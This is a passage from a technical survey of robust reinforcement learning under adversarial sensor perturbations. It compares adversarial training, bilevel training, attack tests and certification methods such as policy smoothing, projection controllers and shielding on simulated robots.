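As before, K is the number of updates, σ² bounds the noise in the gradient, Δ is the possible improvement and L measures smoothness. L′ bounds how fast the policy's gradient changes with the reading, and δ measures how far the adversary used in training is from solving its own problem. The proof assumes that gradient estimates are bounded and change smoothly, and that the time spent in each state changes smoothly with the policy and the adversary. Its strictest assumption is that the adversary's objective curves upward by at least μ in every direction of the reading.

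The paper concedes that smoothness and this curvature condition may not strictly hold for deep networks, and lists weaker conditions that might replace them. The curvature condition fails even for a much simpler policy on the hopper, which has 11 sensor readings and three motors. If the average motor command is a linear function of the readings and the noise added to it is fixed, the readings can change in at least eight independent directions without affecting the command. The adversary's objective is flat in these directions, so no positive μ satisfies the condition. Even convergence to a stationary point is therefore unproven for the robots in the experiments.

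### Returns with and without attacks

The experiments use simulated robots and proximal policy optimisation. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the policy from ordinary training scored 5,048 without attacks and −213 under the worst of six attacks. The policy from adversarial training scored 1,412 without attacks and 1,079 under the worst attack.

If the condition on readings held exactly, these numbers would put a lower limit on the optimality gap. V* would be at least 5,048, because an ordinary policy earns that much, and the adversarially trained policy's robust value is at most 1,079. The gap would therefore be at least 3,969, nearly four fifths of the return known to be possible. If the condition fails, some unknown part of this difference is return that even an optimal robust policy would lose.

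For the humanoid, the most complex robot in the study, Li and colleagues ran only the four attacks that required the least computation. The ordinary policy earned a reward of 5,227 without attacks and 910 under the strongest of the four. The adversarially trained policy earned 551 without attacks and 522 under the strongest. Attacks reduced its reward less, but it earned less than the ordinary policy in both conditions.

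### A trap with two states

Li and colleagues constructed a problem to demonstrate sticky stationary points, and it shows how an adversary can cause such failures. In state 1, action a₂ gives a reward of −0.1 and almost always keeps the agent there. Action a₁ gives −0.45 but leads to state 2 with probability 0.3. In state 2, the reward is 0.5 whatever the agent does. Action a₁ keeps the agent in state 2 with probability 0.8, while a₂ returns it to state 1 with probability 0.99. The discount factor is 0.9, and episodes start in either state with equal probability.

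The best policy chooses a₁ in both states and earns 1.03, while choosing a₂ in both earns −0.65. The adversary can make either state look like the other, but a₁ is the best action in both, so V* is also 1.03.

Ordinary training easily moves away from a policy that always chooses a₂. Raising the probability of a₁ in state 2 lengthens the agent's stays there, and once that probability exceeds about 0.78, choosing a₁ in state 1 is also worth the reward it gives up. The adversary can prevent this improvement. If the policy chooses a₁ more often on reading 2 than on reading 1, the adversary can swap the readings, so that the agent gives up reward by choosing a₁ in state 1 and then quickly leaves state 2.

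The adversary can also show the same reading in both states, so that the policy always uses the larger of its two probabilities of a₁. The next table, calculated from the paper's numbers, gives the return when the policy chooses a₁ with the same probability in both states.

| Probability of a₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −0.65 | −0.78 | −0.94 | −0.71 | −0.12 | 1.03 |

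Any small shift towards a₁, in one state or both, therefore lowers the robust value. Always choosing a₂ is a strict local optimum with a gap of 1.67, although ordinary training has no local optimum there. Li and colleagues report that about a third of starting policies lead to this policy.

They say that, in general, the adversary reshapes the landscape. It lowers the objective most at policies that react strongly to the reading, and in this example the route to the best policy runs through them. Here the policies that no attack can harm also form two regions that meet at a single point, where the probability of a₁ is about 0.78 in both states. The best policy lies on one side of this point and the poor local optimum on the other.

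A policy can be immune to attack and still have a low robust value. The worst policy in the example chooses a₁ in state 1 and a₂ in state 2. It earns −2.09, and no attack can lower that. Similarly, the adversarially trained policy for Ant lost less than 4% of its return under the worst attack, but its return without an attack was only 1,709.

### Training against a milder adversary

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is a bilevel method, in which the adversary and the policy optimise different objectives:

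1. For each recorded state, the adversary looks for the permitted reading that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
2. The policy takes a step that raises its return when it receives those readings.

The reading that changes the action most need not lower the return most, so this adversary is usually weaker than the strongest one. The method therefore raises the objective for policies whose return the strongest adversary would lower most. If the same action is best for every permitted reading, the method also leaves the best policy unchanged, because no adversary can lower that policy's return.

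In the two-state example, the reading that changes the action probabilities the most is always the other state, so training evaluates the policy with its two rows swapped. This is the ordinary problem with the policy's rows relabeled, and the trap disappears. But the objective no longer equals the robust value. For the policy that chooses a₁ in state 1 and a₂ in state 2, the objective is 0.22, while the robust value is −2.09.

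The paper justifies the substitute objective with a theorem about small perturbations. If an adversary follows the gradient of the return, the return falls by at least a constant times the change in action probabilities, up to a smaller error term. The theorem doesn't show that the largest change in action probabilities causes the largest loss. Switching between two equally good actions, for instance, is a large change that doesn't lower the return. The method also has no proof of convergence to the global optimum, and the program simplifies it further by leaving out how the adversary's choice depends on the policy.

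Li and colleagues also tested a version that adds the ordinary training objective, and compared it with three earlier neural defences:

- SA-PPO, from Zhang and colleagues, penalises the policy for changing its action probabilities between the true state and nearby readings.
- RADIAL adds a loss based on proven bounds on how far the network's outputs can move under permitted readings.
- WocaR estimates the policy's worst-case value without training an attacker, and trains the policy to raise it.

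The first number in each cell is the return without attacks, and the second is the lowest return under six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Adversarial | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
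| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| Bilevel | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| Bilevel with ordinary objective | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, the bilevel method's return was more than double that of adversarial training without attacks, and triple under the worst attack. On the humanoid without attacks, its return was 6,177, compared with 551 for adversarial training. Most of adversarial training's loss on these two robots was therefore unnecessary for robustness. On the hopper, however, the lowest return barely improved, from 1,001 to 1,037.

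The gains do not show that the bilevel policies are close to optimal. By the same reasoning as before, if the condition on readings held, the version with the ordinary objective would still have a gap of at least 5,048 − 3,181 = 1,867 on HalfCheetah. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, 2025) reports another method that significantly outperforms earlier defences on the same family of simulated robots, but Li and colleagues' comparison does not include it.

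### What an attack test can establish

A robust value is a minimum over all permitted attacks, but a test covers only a few of them. The ordinary hopper policy shows how much the test result depends on which ones it covers.

| Attack | How it chooses the false reading | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,081 |
| Random | Uniform noise | 2,923 |
| Critic | Lowers an estimate of the action's value | 2,035 |
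| MAD | Changes the action probabilities the most | 1,763 |
| PA-AD | Learns in which direction to push the action | 823 |
| RS | Lowers a value estimate learned for the attack | 756 |
| SA-RL | Learns the whole attack by reinforcement learning | 79 |

False readings can cut this policy's return by at least 97%, but someone who tested only with random noise would conclude that they cut it by 5%. Apart from sampling error, each score is an upper bound on the robust value, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound.

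Learned attackers come closest to the true worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) explains why reinforcement learning suits this task. A fixed policy is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem in which it chooses false readings to lower the agent's return. If the states and actions fit in a small table, dynamic programming solves this problem exactly. For a robot, the attacker is another neural network, which may converge to a poor local optimum and make the policy look more robust than it is.

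In the paper's results, neither learned attacker, SA-RL or PA-AD, found the worst case for the hopper policy trained by the bilevel method with the ordinary objective. They lowered its return to 1,728 and 1,908, while the simpler RS attack lowered it to 1,340. On Ant, the lowest return of the policy trained the same way was 4,171 under the four attacks that need less computation and 2,825 once the learned attackers were included. One of the paper's supplementary tables lists 4,171 as the worst return, apparently because it leaves out the learned attackers.

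Rankings of defences are therefore provisional. The tests show that SA-PPO's policy for HalfCheetah has a robust value of at most about 1,443, but an untried attack could still reduce the bilevel policy's 3,181 to below that. Only a proven lower bound for the bilevel policy could settle the comparison.

### Seventeen runs and one median

Training the same network twice from different random starts can give very different policies, so Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method. They ran the four attacks that need less compute on all of them, selected a median agent by its returns with and without attacks, and ran the two more compute-intensive learned attackers only on that agent. That agent may not be the median under the strongest attack.

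The standard deviation that the paper reports next to each return measures variation across 50 episodes of the selected agent, not between agents. For example, the bilevel HalfCheetah policy's lowest return is 3,181 with a standard deviation of 1,593. The standard error of that average is therefore about 225, but this doesn't show how the other 16 agents performed.

A median also hides failures that occur in fewer than half of the runs. Suppose one run in three ends at a poor local optimum, as in the two-state example. With 17 independent runs, the median agent would be one of the failures in only about 8% of experiments. In the other 92%, the published result would make the method look reliable, even though someone who trains a single policy would face a one-in-three chance of failure. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability limits this risk, which a median does not.

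Performance also depends on the weight the designer gives to the robust part of the bilevel objective. Li and colleagues tried three weights. On HalfCheetah, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased the lowest return from 749 to 3,436 but reduced the return without attacks from 5,133 to 3,843. They chose the weight separately for each robot, so a new robot would need a similar search, including attacks strong enough to reveal which weight works.

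### Four causes of a low score

A low return under attack can have several causes, which require different remedies.

Training can converge to a **poor stationary point**, where the policy does badly against the adversary it trained with even though another policy of the same kind does better. Adversarial training on HalfCheetah and the humanoid fits this description, since the bilevel method found much better policies with the same type of network.

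A policy trained against a weak adversary withstands the attacks it met in training but not stronger ones. SA-PPO penalizes changes in action probabilities, which the MAD attack is designed to cause. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, MAD lowered SA-PPO's return by less than 1%, from 4,875 to 4,833, but the learned PA-AD attack lowered it to 997. *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem over-optimism, meaning that training overestimates how robust the policy is when the worst-case problem is hard to solve. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) finds a related weakness in methods for changed dynamics, where substitute adversaries leave blind spots that can make training unstable or the policy too cautious.

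The uncertainty set may omit the disturbance that actually occurs. Li and colleagues point out that a policy insensitive to false readings is not necessarily robust to changed dynamics, because when the dynamics change, the policy sees the true state and the disturbance comes after its decision. For example, a walking robot trained against sensor noise may still fall on ice. The set can also be too large, which makes the policy too cautious.

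Sometimes no policy has both a high ordinary return and a high robust value. In the example with states A and B, the best ordinary policy earns 1 from each state without attacks and nothing under attack, while the coin toss earns 1/2 either way. The trade-off on HalfCheetah as the weight changes looks similar, but imperfect training could also cause it. If the condition on readings held, the best policy would have both a high ordinary return and a high robust value, and the trade-off would be due entirely to imperfect training.

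A small proven optimality gap would rule out the first two causes, poor stationary points and a weak adversary, because the gap is defined relative to the best policy and uses both policies' true worst-case returns. The guarantee would not correct the uncertainty set or remove a real conflict, but it would help identify such a conflict. If a policy is provably within 50 points of V* and its worst-case return is still 3,000 below the best ordinary return, at least 2,950 points of that difference are unavoidable for any policy under that uncertainty set.

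The comparison by Li and colleagues doesn't show how much more return a provable method would have achieved, because it includes only neural methods, none with a proven bound on the gap of the trained policies. The cart-pole comparison by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't show this either, because the tabular method's guarantee did not cover that task. Measuring the difference directly would require training neural and provable methods on the same data and uncertainty set, in tasks small enough to compute V* by dynamic programming.

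## Can a trained network be certified after the fact?

A certificate gives a proven lower bound on a policy's robust value, while an attack test gives only an upper bound. The proof depends only on the finished network, so it holds even if training ended at a poor local optimum or a point that is not stationary. Some methods calculate which outputs the network can produce, and others add noise whose effect on the return is known in advance. A third approach builds the guarantee into the controller before training starts.

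### Bounding the network's outputs

Suppose a network estimates the value Q of each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. If a sensor reading can be wrong by up to ε, one can try to bound each estimate over all readings within ε of the observed one. Interval propagation computes these bounds one layer at a time.

Take an invented network with one input x, the angle of a pole, and two hidden ReLU units:

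h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

The network's outputs are Q(left) = h₁ − h₂ and Q(right) = 0.5. The reading is x = 1, with an error of up to 0.1, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.1. Q(left) is therefore at least 0.7, which is greater than Q(right). This proves that the policy chooses left for every permitted reading.

With an error of up to 0.2, h₁ can be as low as 0.6 and h₂ as high as 0.2. The bound on Q(left) drops to 0.4, and the proof fails. Yet the true minimum is 0.6, so left is still the best action everywhere. The bound is too low because h₁ is lowest at x = 0.8 and h₂ is highest at x = 1.2, and no single reading produces both. This gap between the bound and the true minimum can grow from layer to layer. An exact analysis avoids it but may have to consider every combination of active and inactive units, and a network with two hidden layers of 128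 units has up to 2^256, or about 10^77, combinations.

CARRL, a method by Lütjens and colleagues, lies between these extremes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CARRL as propagating intervals but approximating the ReLU units by linear functions. In each state, CARRL takes the action with the highest guaranteed worst-case Q-value. However, Q is only the network's estimate of the return, so if the network overestimates every return by 50, the guaranteed value can also be 50 too high. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) states that CARRL suits only environments with few observed quantities.

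A proof that the action stays the same is more useful, because it does not depend on whether Q is accurate. If no permitted reading changes any action during an episode, attacks cannot change the return either. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced SA-PPO, certified individual actions in this way. Kumar, Levine and Feizi object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that if the proof fails at even one step, the bound on the total reward becomes useless or impractical to compute. In the video game Pong, one uncertified action is enough to cause this, even when the ball is far from the paddle and the action hardly matters. The approach also does not work for motors with continuous torque, because a different reading usually changes the action at least slightly.

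### Adding noise to the observations

Kumar and colleagues certify the return of a whole episode and allow individual actions to change. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in every observation before the network processes it. The adversary may choose each perturbation after seeing the episode so far, but the square root of the sum of all squared changes in the episode must not exceed a budget B.

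Suppose that without an attack the noisy policy succeeds with probability at least p, where success can mean reaching any chosen return. Under every permitted attack, it then succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The proof has three steps:

1. An adversary that randomises is no stronger than the best deterministic one, since at least one of its random choices does as much damage as the average.
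2. No deterministic adversary can do more damage than in one extreme case. There, the episode succeeds exactly when the noise on the first number of the first observation is below some threshold, and the adversary spends its whole budget on that number.
3. For the success probability to be p, the threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p). The attack raises the number by B, so the noise must now stay below σΦ⁻¹(p) − B. The probability of this is the bound.

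The second step is the difficult one because later perturbations can depend on earlier noise, in which case the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution. The extreme case also shows that improving the formula requires more information about the policy or the environment.

Suppose the noisy policy succeeds in 9,700 of 10,000 unattacked test episodes. Kumar and colleagues' statistical margin for m episodes and error probability α is √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), which is 0.0136 for α = 0.05. So p is at least 0.97 − 0.0136 ≈ 0.956 with 95% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(0.956) is about 1.71. For a budget equal to σ, the bound is Φ(1.71 − 1) ≈ 0.76.

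| Budget divided by σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified probability of success | 96% | 89% | 76% | 39% | 10% |

Applying the formula to every possible return and adding up the results gives a bound on the expected return. Suppose an episode earns 0, 100 or 200, and the policy earns at least 100 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.9. Its expected return is 100 · 0.99 + 100 · 0.9 = 189. With a budget of σ, the two probabilities fall to 0.908 and 0.611 at worst, so the expected return is at least about 152.

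Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The certificates were informative on cart-pole and on a version of Pong that ends after one point, because the certified lower bound on the smoothed policy's return was higher than the return that undefended agents earned under an actual attack. But the method did not scale to a full game of Pong, which lasts much longer.

### The effect of the horizon

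Wu and colleagues limit each perturbation to a length of ε. Over H steps, their combined length can reach ε√H, so B/σ becomes ε√H/σ. If ε is a tenth of σ, this ratio is 1 after 100 steps, 2 after 400 and 3 after 900. If the unattacked policy is equally likely to succeed at all three horizons, the table gives certified probabilities of 76%, 39% and 10%. A certificate thus holds for a particular perturbation size and horizon, and increasing either can make it worthless.

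CROP, their framework, offers several floors. One bounds the expected return and subtracts

√(2/π) · (J_max − J_min) · ε√H/σ

from the average return of the noisy policy, where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. When ε√H equals σ, this subtracts 80% of the entire range. A tighter version bounds a percentile of the returns. In the same case, the median return under attack is at least as high as the 16th percentile without an attack.

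For deterministic environments, CROP also provides an absolute floor, which uses noise in a different way. The policy averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the current observation and takes the action with the highest average. This averaging limits how fast the values can change with the reading, so one can calculate a radius within which the action stays the same. If all values lie between 0 and 10, and the two best actions have averages of 8 and 6, the radius is

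(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)) ≈ 0.29σ

More noise increases the factor σ but also tends to bring the two averages closer, so the largest radius usually occurs at an intermediate noise level.

The program then searches through the possible episodes. At ε = 0, the only one is the episode without an attack. When ε exceeds the radius in some state, the adversary may be able to make the agent take the second-best action there, so the search follows both actions. The floor is the lowest return on any branch. Twenty such states with two possible actions each produce about a million episodes, so Wu and colleagues prune the search.

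They certified policies from nine training methods. On the video game Freeway, the absolute floor equalled the return under a standard gradient-based attack over a wide range of ε, so neither the certificate nor the attack could be improved there. On Pong, the floor was above zero only when the noise and perturbations were small. Some policies had the same return under attack but very different certified floors.

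### Which policy the certificate covers

Smoothing certifies a policy that adds noise to the trained network's observations, or averages over noise, rather than the trained network itself. This policy may perform worse. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), where several agents must reach their goals without colliding, smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate to about 65% even without attacks. The paper therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed network, which has no certificate, and treats the smoothed policy's certificate only as a check that the network responds smoothly to its input.

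Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that certified lower bounds on return are far below the returns the same agents get without noise, and quickly drop to zero as the permitted perturbation grows. Their method trains the network to have larger certified radii, which raises the certified return to as much as twice that of earlier methods.

Another option is to improve the calculation instead of the network. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains higher floors for large budgets, particularly on Freeway, and extends them to other ways of measuring a perturbation. Li, Panda and Xiang build on that method to certify a risk-averse measure of the return R, (1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)] with β below zero. For example, if R is 0 or 10 with equal probability and β = −0.5, the measure is about 1.4 and the expected return is 5. The measure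 is never above the expected return, so a floor for the measure is also a floor for the expected return, but the reverse does not hold. They found that risk-averse training generally raised the floors, especially for large perturbations, but that too much risk aversion lowered them again.

### Building the guarantee into the controller

Smoothing protects against false observations. For changed dynamics, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, proposed a network that can take only actions proven to keep the system stable. Their main disturbance model is

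dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖

Here x is the state, u the action and w an unknown disturbance. The designer knows the matrices A, B, C, D and G. The disturbance can behave in any way within a limit that depends on the state and the action, so it can represent an outside force or the error from approximating a nonlinear system with linear equations.

The method works as follows:

1. A standard solver finds a linear controller u = Kx and a function V(x) = xᵀPx that measures the distance from the target state. It ensures that under this controller, V falls at a rate of at least αV whatever the disturbance.
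2. For each state x, the safe set C(x) contains all actions for which V still falls at this rate under the worst disturbance. It is never empty because it contains Kx.
3. The neural network outputs an action. If the action is outside C(x), a final layer replaces it with the closest action in C(x).
4. Training adjusts the network through this final layer, so the network can learn which safe actions cost least.

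A made-up system with one state shows what the projection does. Let dx/dt = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, V = x² and α = 1. At x = 1, the worst disturbance is 0.5, and V changes at a rate of 2(1 + u + 0.5), which is at most −1 if u ≤ −2. The final layer therefore changes a network output of −1.5 to −2 and leaves an output of −3 unchanged.

This guarantee holds for any network weights, so it applies throughout training and wherever training ends. It ensures that the system returns to its target state but does not limit the total cost. In the example, the safe set also includes u = −1,000, no matter how much such a strong action adds to the total cost.

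Donti and colleagues compared controllers in five simulated systems. Each cell gives the loss under the original dynamics, then the loss under a disturbance chosen to harm that controller. Lower losses are better. PPO is proximal policy optimisation, and the adversarially trained controller uses Pinto and colleagues' method.

| System | PPO | Adversarially trained | Robust linear | PPO with projection |
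|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, D = 0 | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic, D ≠ 0 | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Without projection, PPO became unstable in three systems and had far higher losses in the other two. The adversarially trained controller became unstable in both synthetic systems. The projected controller remained stable in all five systems. Under the original dynamics, it always had a lower loss than the robust linear controller, which has the same stability guarantee.

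Under the harmful disturbance, the results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests, which is that controllers without a guarantee either became unstable or had much larger losses. On the microgrid, a small local power network, the adversarially trained controller's loss was about a quarter of the projected controller's, and the linear controller did better than both. This is consistent with a guarantee that covers stability but not the size of the loss.

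The guarantee also depends on the disturbance model. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, here a two-dimensional drone with two thrusters, the limits on the disturbance w hold only near the target state. Donti and colleagues therefore started these tests from states where the safe controllers are guaranteed to keep the system within the area where the limits hold.

### Floors for an environment known only from data

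When the dynamics are unknown, one can estimate them from data and include the estimation error in the uncertainty set. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, do this with a confidence interval for each unknown transition probability. If there are U such probabilities, each interval is built to miss the true value with probability at most β/U, so all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − β. When they are all correct, the true environment lies in the set, and a policy's true value is at least its worst-case value over the set.

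The machine in the earlier example earns 1 per step until it breaks down, with γ = 0.9. The true chance of a breakdown is 0.1 per step, which makes a running machine worth 5.26. If engineers observe 10 breakdowns in 100 steps, the 95% interval for that chance runs from 0.049 to 0.176, and the certified value is 3.87. With 100 breakdowns in 1,000 steps, the upper end falls to 0.120 and the certified value rises to 4.80. But if the breakdown rate is one of 10,000 unknown probabilities, its interval must be much wider to keep 95% confidence in all the intervals together. Its upper end is then about 0.150 even after 1,000 steps, and the certified value is 4.26.

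Schnitzer and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by dividing the state into components. For example, ten machines that are each either working or broken have 1,024 joint states, and without further structure each joint state needs its own transition distribution. If a machine's chance of failure depends only on its own condition and that of two neighbours, there are eight cases per machine, or 80 in total. Every observed step also provides data about all ten machines.

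The shape of the combined uncertainty set then makes the worst case hard to compute. Schnitzer and colleagues replace the set with a slightly larger one that linear programming can handle. This can only lower the computed value, so the floor remains valid. On an aircraft collision-avoidance problem with about 11,000 states, the best version of this method took 44 seconds and the exact calculation took 2,536, and their values agreed to two decimals. In the learning experiments, at 99.99% confidence, it needed 60,000 recorded trajectories to reach the floor that a method without components reached after a million.

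Their policies come from dynamic programming, but the argument about the true environment applies to any policy. For a finite set of states, one could compute a trained neural network's worst-case performance over the same intervals and use it as a lower bound on the network's performance in the true environment. However, the network could be far from optimal for the estimated set, whereas the dynamic-programming policy is close to optimal.

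### Shielding

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions while another program learns. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield from confidence intervals like those above. The designer specifies an event to avoid and the highest acceptable probability p of that event. The shield treats p as a budget. It allows a choice of action only if the expected budget needed in the next state, under the worst transition probabilities the intervals allow, is no more than what remains.

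For example, suppose the remaining budget is 0.10. A risky action leads, with a worst-case probability of 0.3, to a state that requires a budget of 0.4, and otherwise to a safe state that requires none. The action therefore requires a budget of 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.12, so the shield does not let the agent take it with certainty. But the shield does allow a policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.8 and a completely safe one otherwise, since this requires only 0.8 · 0.12 = 0.096.

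If the true environment lies in the set, every policy that follows the shield respects the limit p during training and afterwards. A neural network behind the shield therefore needs no convergence guarantee to be safe. The theorem certifies the probability of avoiding the event, not the return.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound how much the shield reduces the return. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy that the shield allows has a return within 2ε_T/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy in the true environment. The quantity ε_T grows with the estimation error and is smaller if some policy stays well below the limit p. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that every distribution in the set is within 0.001 of the true one in total variation, and that some policy stays 0.05 below the limit. Even if all other errors are zero, ε_T is about 0.40 and the bound is about 8, while the maximum possible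 return is 10. More data bring the bound closer to zero. But the bound applies to the best policy that the shield allows, and a network trained behind the shield may still end at a poor local optimum.

The experiments used three simulated environments, each in two versions, and intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields met their safety limits. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often violated its limit when it had little data, although it frequently earned more reward. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the measured rates. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

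Intervals also cannot rule out an outcome that has never occurred. After 1,000 observations without it, a 95% interval still allows a probability of about 0.4%. The program therefore needs either a list of the possible transitions in advance or an assumed minimum probability for every possible transition.

### The true worst case lies between the floor and the attack

If a certificate proves an expected return of at least 50 and an attack lowers the average return to 80, the policy's robust value lies between 50 and 80, apart from sampling error. Both results must concern the same policy and the same set of perturbations, so a lower bound for a smoothed policy cannot be combined in this way with an attack on the unsmoothed network.

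The gap between the certified lower bound and the upper bound found by attack shows how much remains unknown, but not which bound is loose. Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents and found them much more robust than the certificates guaranteed, but could not tell whether the certificates were too low or the attack too weak. A better proof would raise the lower bound, and a stronger attack would reduce the upper one.

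Even if a policy's certified floor equals its return under attack, the two numbers determine only V_π and not the optimality gap, which also depends on V*. A certificate for one policy and an attack on another can show that the second policy has a gap. If the first has a certified floor of 50 and an attack reduces the second's return to 30, the second policy's gap is at least 20.

An upper limit on the gap requires an upper limit on V*. Neither a certificate nor an attack provides one, but the task sometimes does. If no policy can earn more than 500 on the cart-pole task, a policy certified to earn at least 480 has a gap of at most 20. If the policy were certified to earn only 150, the gap could be as large as 350.
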